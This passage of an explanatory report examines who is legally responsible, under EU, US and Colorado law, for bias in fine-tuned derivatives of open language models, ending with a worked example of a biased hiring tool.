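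*Don't Trust the Label* cites a figure that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. Upstream developers can make good documentation more likely by publishing a partly completed template and a script that runs the bias tests, so that downstream developers have little to write.

### What a hosted service can check

A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights can test the finished model, verify the customer's identity, look for signs of forbidden use and switch the model off. But it can't see what the customer does with the outputs.

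Gated downloads require people to identify themselves and accept the terms before they get the weights, so the developer has a record of who agreed to what. But after the download, the developer has no more insight into how people use the weights than it would with any other download.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, either the customer or the original developer could count as the one who modified it, which can affect who is legally responsible. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) treats control of the weights as a potentially important factor in deciding between them.

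### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name is the provider, and has most of the duties. An organisation that uses a system in its work is a deployer.

Fine-tuning rarely makes someone the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, that happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. As an indication, the modifier must have used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. A common estimate for training is

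computing ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. A firm that fine-tunes the model once on 10,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original counts as a model with systemic risk.

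This threshold has little to do with bias. A few hundred examples can change how a model talks about social groups, but no realistic amount of fine-tuning on hiring records would use a third of the computing that trained the original model. Even above the threshold, the modifier only has to document its own changes and data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

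The rules for systems matter much more here. The Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the current text, someone becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- They put their own name on an existing high-risk system.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
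- They change the purpose of another system, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid sharing what it knows about bias by including this restriction in its terms.

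A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even open-source ones. It isn't clear how this would work for a model that thousands of firms download without contacting the developer.

The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a tool for filtering and ranking candidates is high-risk when its scores are the main input to the decision, while a tool for finding discriminatory wording in a job advert is not. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) points out that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

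Lawyers describe the legal position of general tools differently. DLA Piper (2026) says that the user defines the purpose of a general chatbot and so may take on the provider's duties. Mayer Brown stresses that if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. A developer that doesn't want its chatbot used to choose job candidates should therefore explicitly exclude that use.

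### Duties of the upstream developer in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models normally have to document their models for authorities and for the companies that build on them. Open-source developers are exempt from both duties unless their model has systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

A developer whose licence prohibits discriminatory uses may still qualify for this exemption. The European Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, but it doesn't allow licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence requires this above 700 million monthly users, so it doesn't appear to qualify.

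Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. None of the duties on these providers requires an open-source developer whose model poses no systemic risk to test whether fine-tuning undoes a mitigation.

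### Bias testing and sensitive data in the EU

Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A recruitment system on the market by December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

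Testing for some biases requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, religion or health, which EU privacy law generally restricts the use of. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, extends the exception to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, so an upstream developer can now rely on it. The regulation doesn't require these newly covered parties to test for bias.

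The new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, sets six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access to it, and keep it from other parties. It must also delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, and record why using the data was necessary. In January 2026, European data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to limit the exception clearly and to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

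Two of these conditions make it harder to trace a bias through a chain of derivatives. A firm can't send the sensitive records to the upstream developer for diagnosis, and it may have to delete them before it makes the next version of its tool. Invented test cases, such as BBQ questions or applications with changed names, avoid both problems. Gender and age aren't in the sensitive categories, so firms can test for bias on either one under the ordinary privacy rules.

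### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

US federal law prohibits employment discrimination whether or not the employer uses AI. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for treating people differently because of their race or sex. It can also be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group (disparate impact), unless the practice is necessary for the job. Even a necessary practice is unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people.

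Since 2025, on President Trump's orders, federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact rule, but rejected applicants can still sue under it. Title VII also restricts the remedies, because an employer can't adjust test scores or use different pass marks according to race or sex. It can't, for example, add points to every woman's score.

Mobley v. Workday is the main case about who is legally responsible for a hiring tool. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after many rejections from employers that used its screening tools. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had plausibly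 delegated advancing and rejecting candidates to it.

In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward for applicants nationwide, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to meet a lenient standard. Applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive says two appeals courts have accepted that argument, but the California court refused to dismiss the claim. In June, People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported that claims under California law could also continue. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated.

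The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the agency theory could greatly expand vendors' liability. The theory would be harder to apply to the developer of an open base model, because an employer that downloads and modifies the weights itself doesn't delegate any decisions to the developer.

### Colorado's replacement law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. The law never took effect. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in April 2026, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case with an equal protection argument. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

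DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies mainly on disclosure instead. According to CFO Dive, employers must tell people when they use covered tools and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, describe the tool's role in it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

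EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the state has removed important safety and testing requirements. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in an interview with CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). One provision particularly relevant to derivatives bars developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

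### The US order on "woke AI"

Some of the dispute is about whether mitigations are themselves a form of bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers don't deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology, and its examples of that ideology include manipulating how races or sexes are represented and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

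In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The order applies only to government purchases, but companies that sell the same model to everyone have a reason to adapt it for all customers.

Supporters of the order point to real failures. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Vikings and popes because Google had tried too hard to diversify its images. Rozado's finding that ChatGPT leaned left on political tests supports the view that post-training can add a slant. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that the order relies on disclosure and doesn't tell companies what their models may say.

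Critics say the government is using its buying power to impose its own ideology. They fear that vague terms will lead companies to remove useful mitigations rather than risk losing a contract. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology argued that woke AI does not exist, and that AI either discriminates or works for everyone.

The two sides disagree more about some mitigations than others. Training a model to answer "unknown" when it has no evidence about a person fits both the order and ordinary anti-discrimination aims. Training it to portray a larger share of surgeons as women than in real life is much more likely to be called manipulation. A developer selling to the US government should document which kind of mitigation it has used, because disclosing a model's specifications and tests is one way to show compliance with the order.

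### The debate over publishing weights

Governments could also limit derivatives by restricting which models companies may publish. NTIA considered this in 2024, after asking the public for comments. Supporters of restrictions worried mostly about weapons and cyberattacks, and stressed that nobody can recall published weights. Supporters of openness, including Meta and Mozilla, argued that open models increase competition and let outsiders find and fix problems, including bias. A middle position was to monitor the risks and act only if evidence showed that open models were more dangerous than the alternatives.

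In its report, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open models or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act on it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and that July his AI Action Plan went further by encouraging open models. The plan also called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The EU also favours open release for most models, through exemptions for open-source developers. Neither the US nor the EU approach bars a developer from publishing a model on the grounds that its bias mitigation is easy to remove.

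### A hiring tool that rejects women

Suppose a retailer with shops in Germany and Colorado downloads an open chat model. The upstream developer trained it to score applications the same way whatever the applicant's gender, and published it under a RAIL licence. The retailer fine-tunes the model on 10,000 of its own past hiring decisions and uses it to decide whom to interview. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, the model selects 300 men and 210 women.

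In the US, the most obvious claim is against the retailer. Women's selection rate is 70% of men's, below the 80% threshold that federal guidelines have used since 1978 as a rough sign of disparate impact. If women sue, the retailer will have to show that the tool measures something necessary for the job, and showing that it predicts managers' past decisions may not be enough. The women could also point to a less discriminatory alternative, perhaps the original model with a good prompt, if it selects capable staff equally well. From January 2027, the retailer must also give rejected applicants in Colorado the required information.

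German laws based on EU equality rules already prohibit indirect sex discrimination in hiring, and the delay to the AI Act doesn't affect them. Once a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer has to prove there was none. Under the AI Act, the retailer is both provider and deployer, because it has turned a general model into a recruitment system for its own use. If it introduces the tool after 2 December 2027, it must first examine the old hiring decisions for bias. If it introduces the tool earlier, the high-risk duties apply only after a substantial modification. Retraining the model to remove the bias might count as one, which unfortunately gives the retailer a reason not to retrain it.

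The upstream developer has much less legal responsibility. It didn't choose the retailer's data or reject anyone, and if the EU's open-source exemption applies, it doesn't even have to supply documentation for downstream developers. It can terminate the licence because the tool has a discriminatory effect, but it will probably never learn that the tool exists. Its legal position would be weaker if it had advertised that the mitigation survives fine-tuning, since a false claim could amount to deceptive marketing. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model's provider is the developer that uploaded the weights, not the site that hosted them.

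If the retailer had bought the finished tool from a software vendor, in the EU the vendor would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer. In the US, the applicants could sue the retailer and, on the reasoning in Mobley, might be able to sue the vendor as the retailer's agent. A contract that made the vendor responsible for every discrimination claim wouldn't protect the retailer in Colorado.

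Whoever is liable, the retailer can check whether fine-tuning introduced the bias by giving the base model and the finished tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If only the tool favours men, the retailer should retrain it on a better target than its managers' decisions, such as how well employees later did the job, and test the new version before using it on real applicants.
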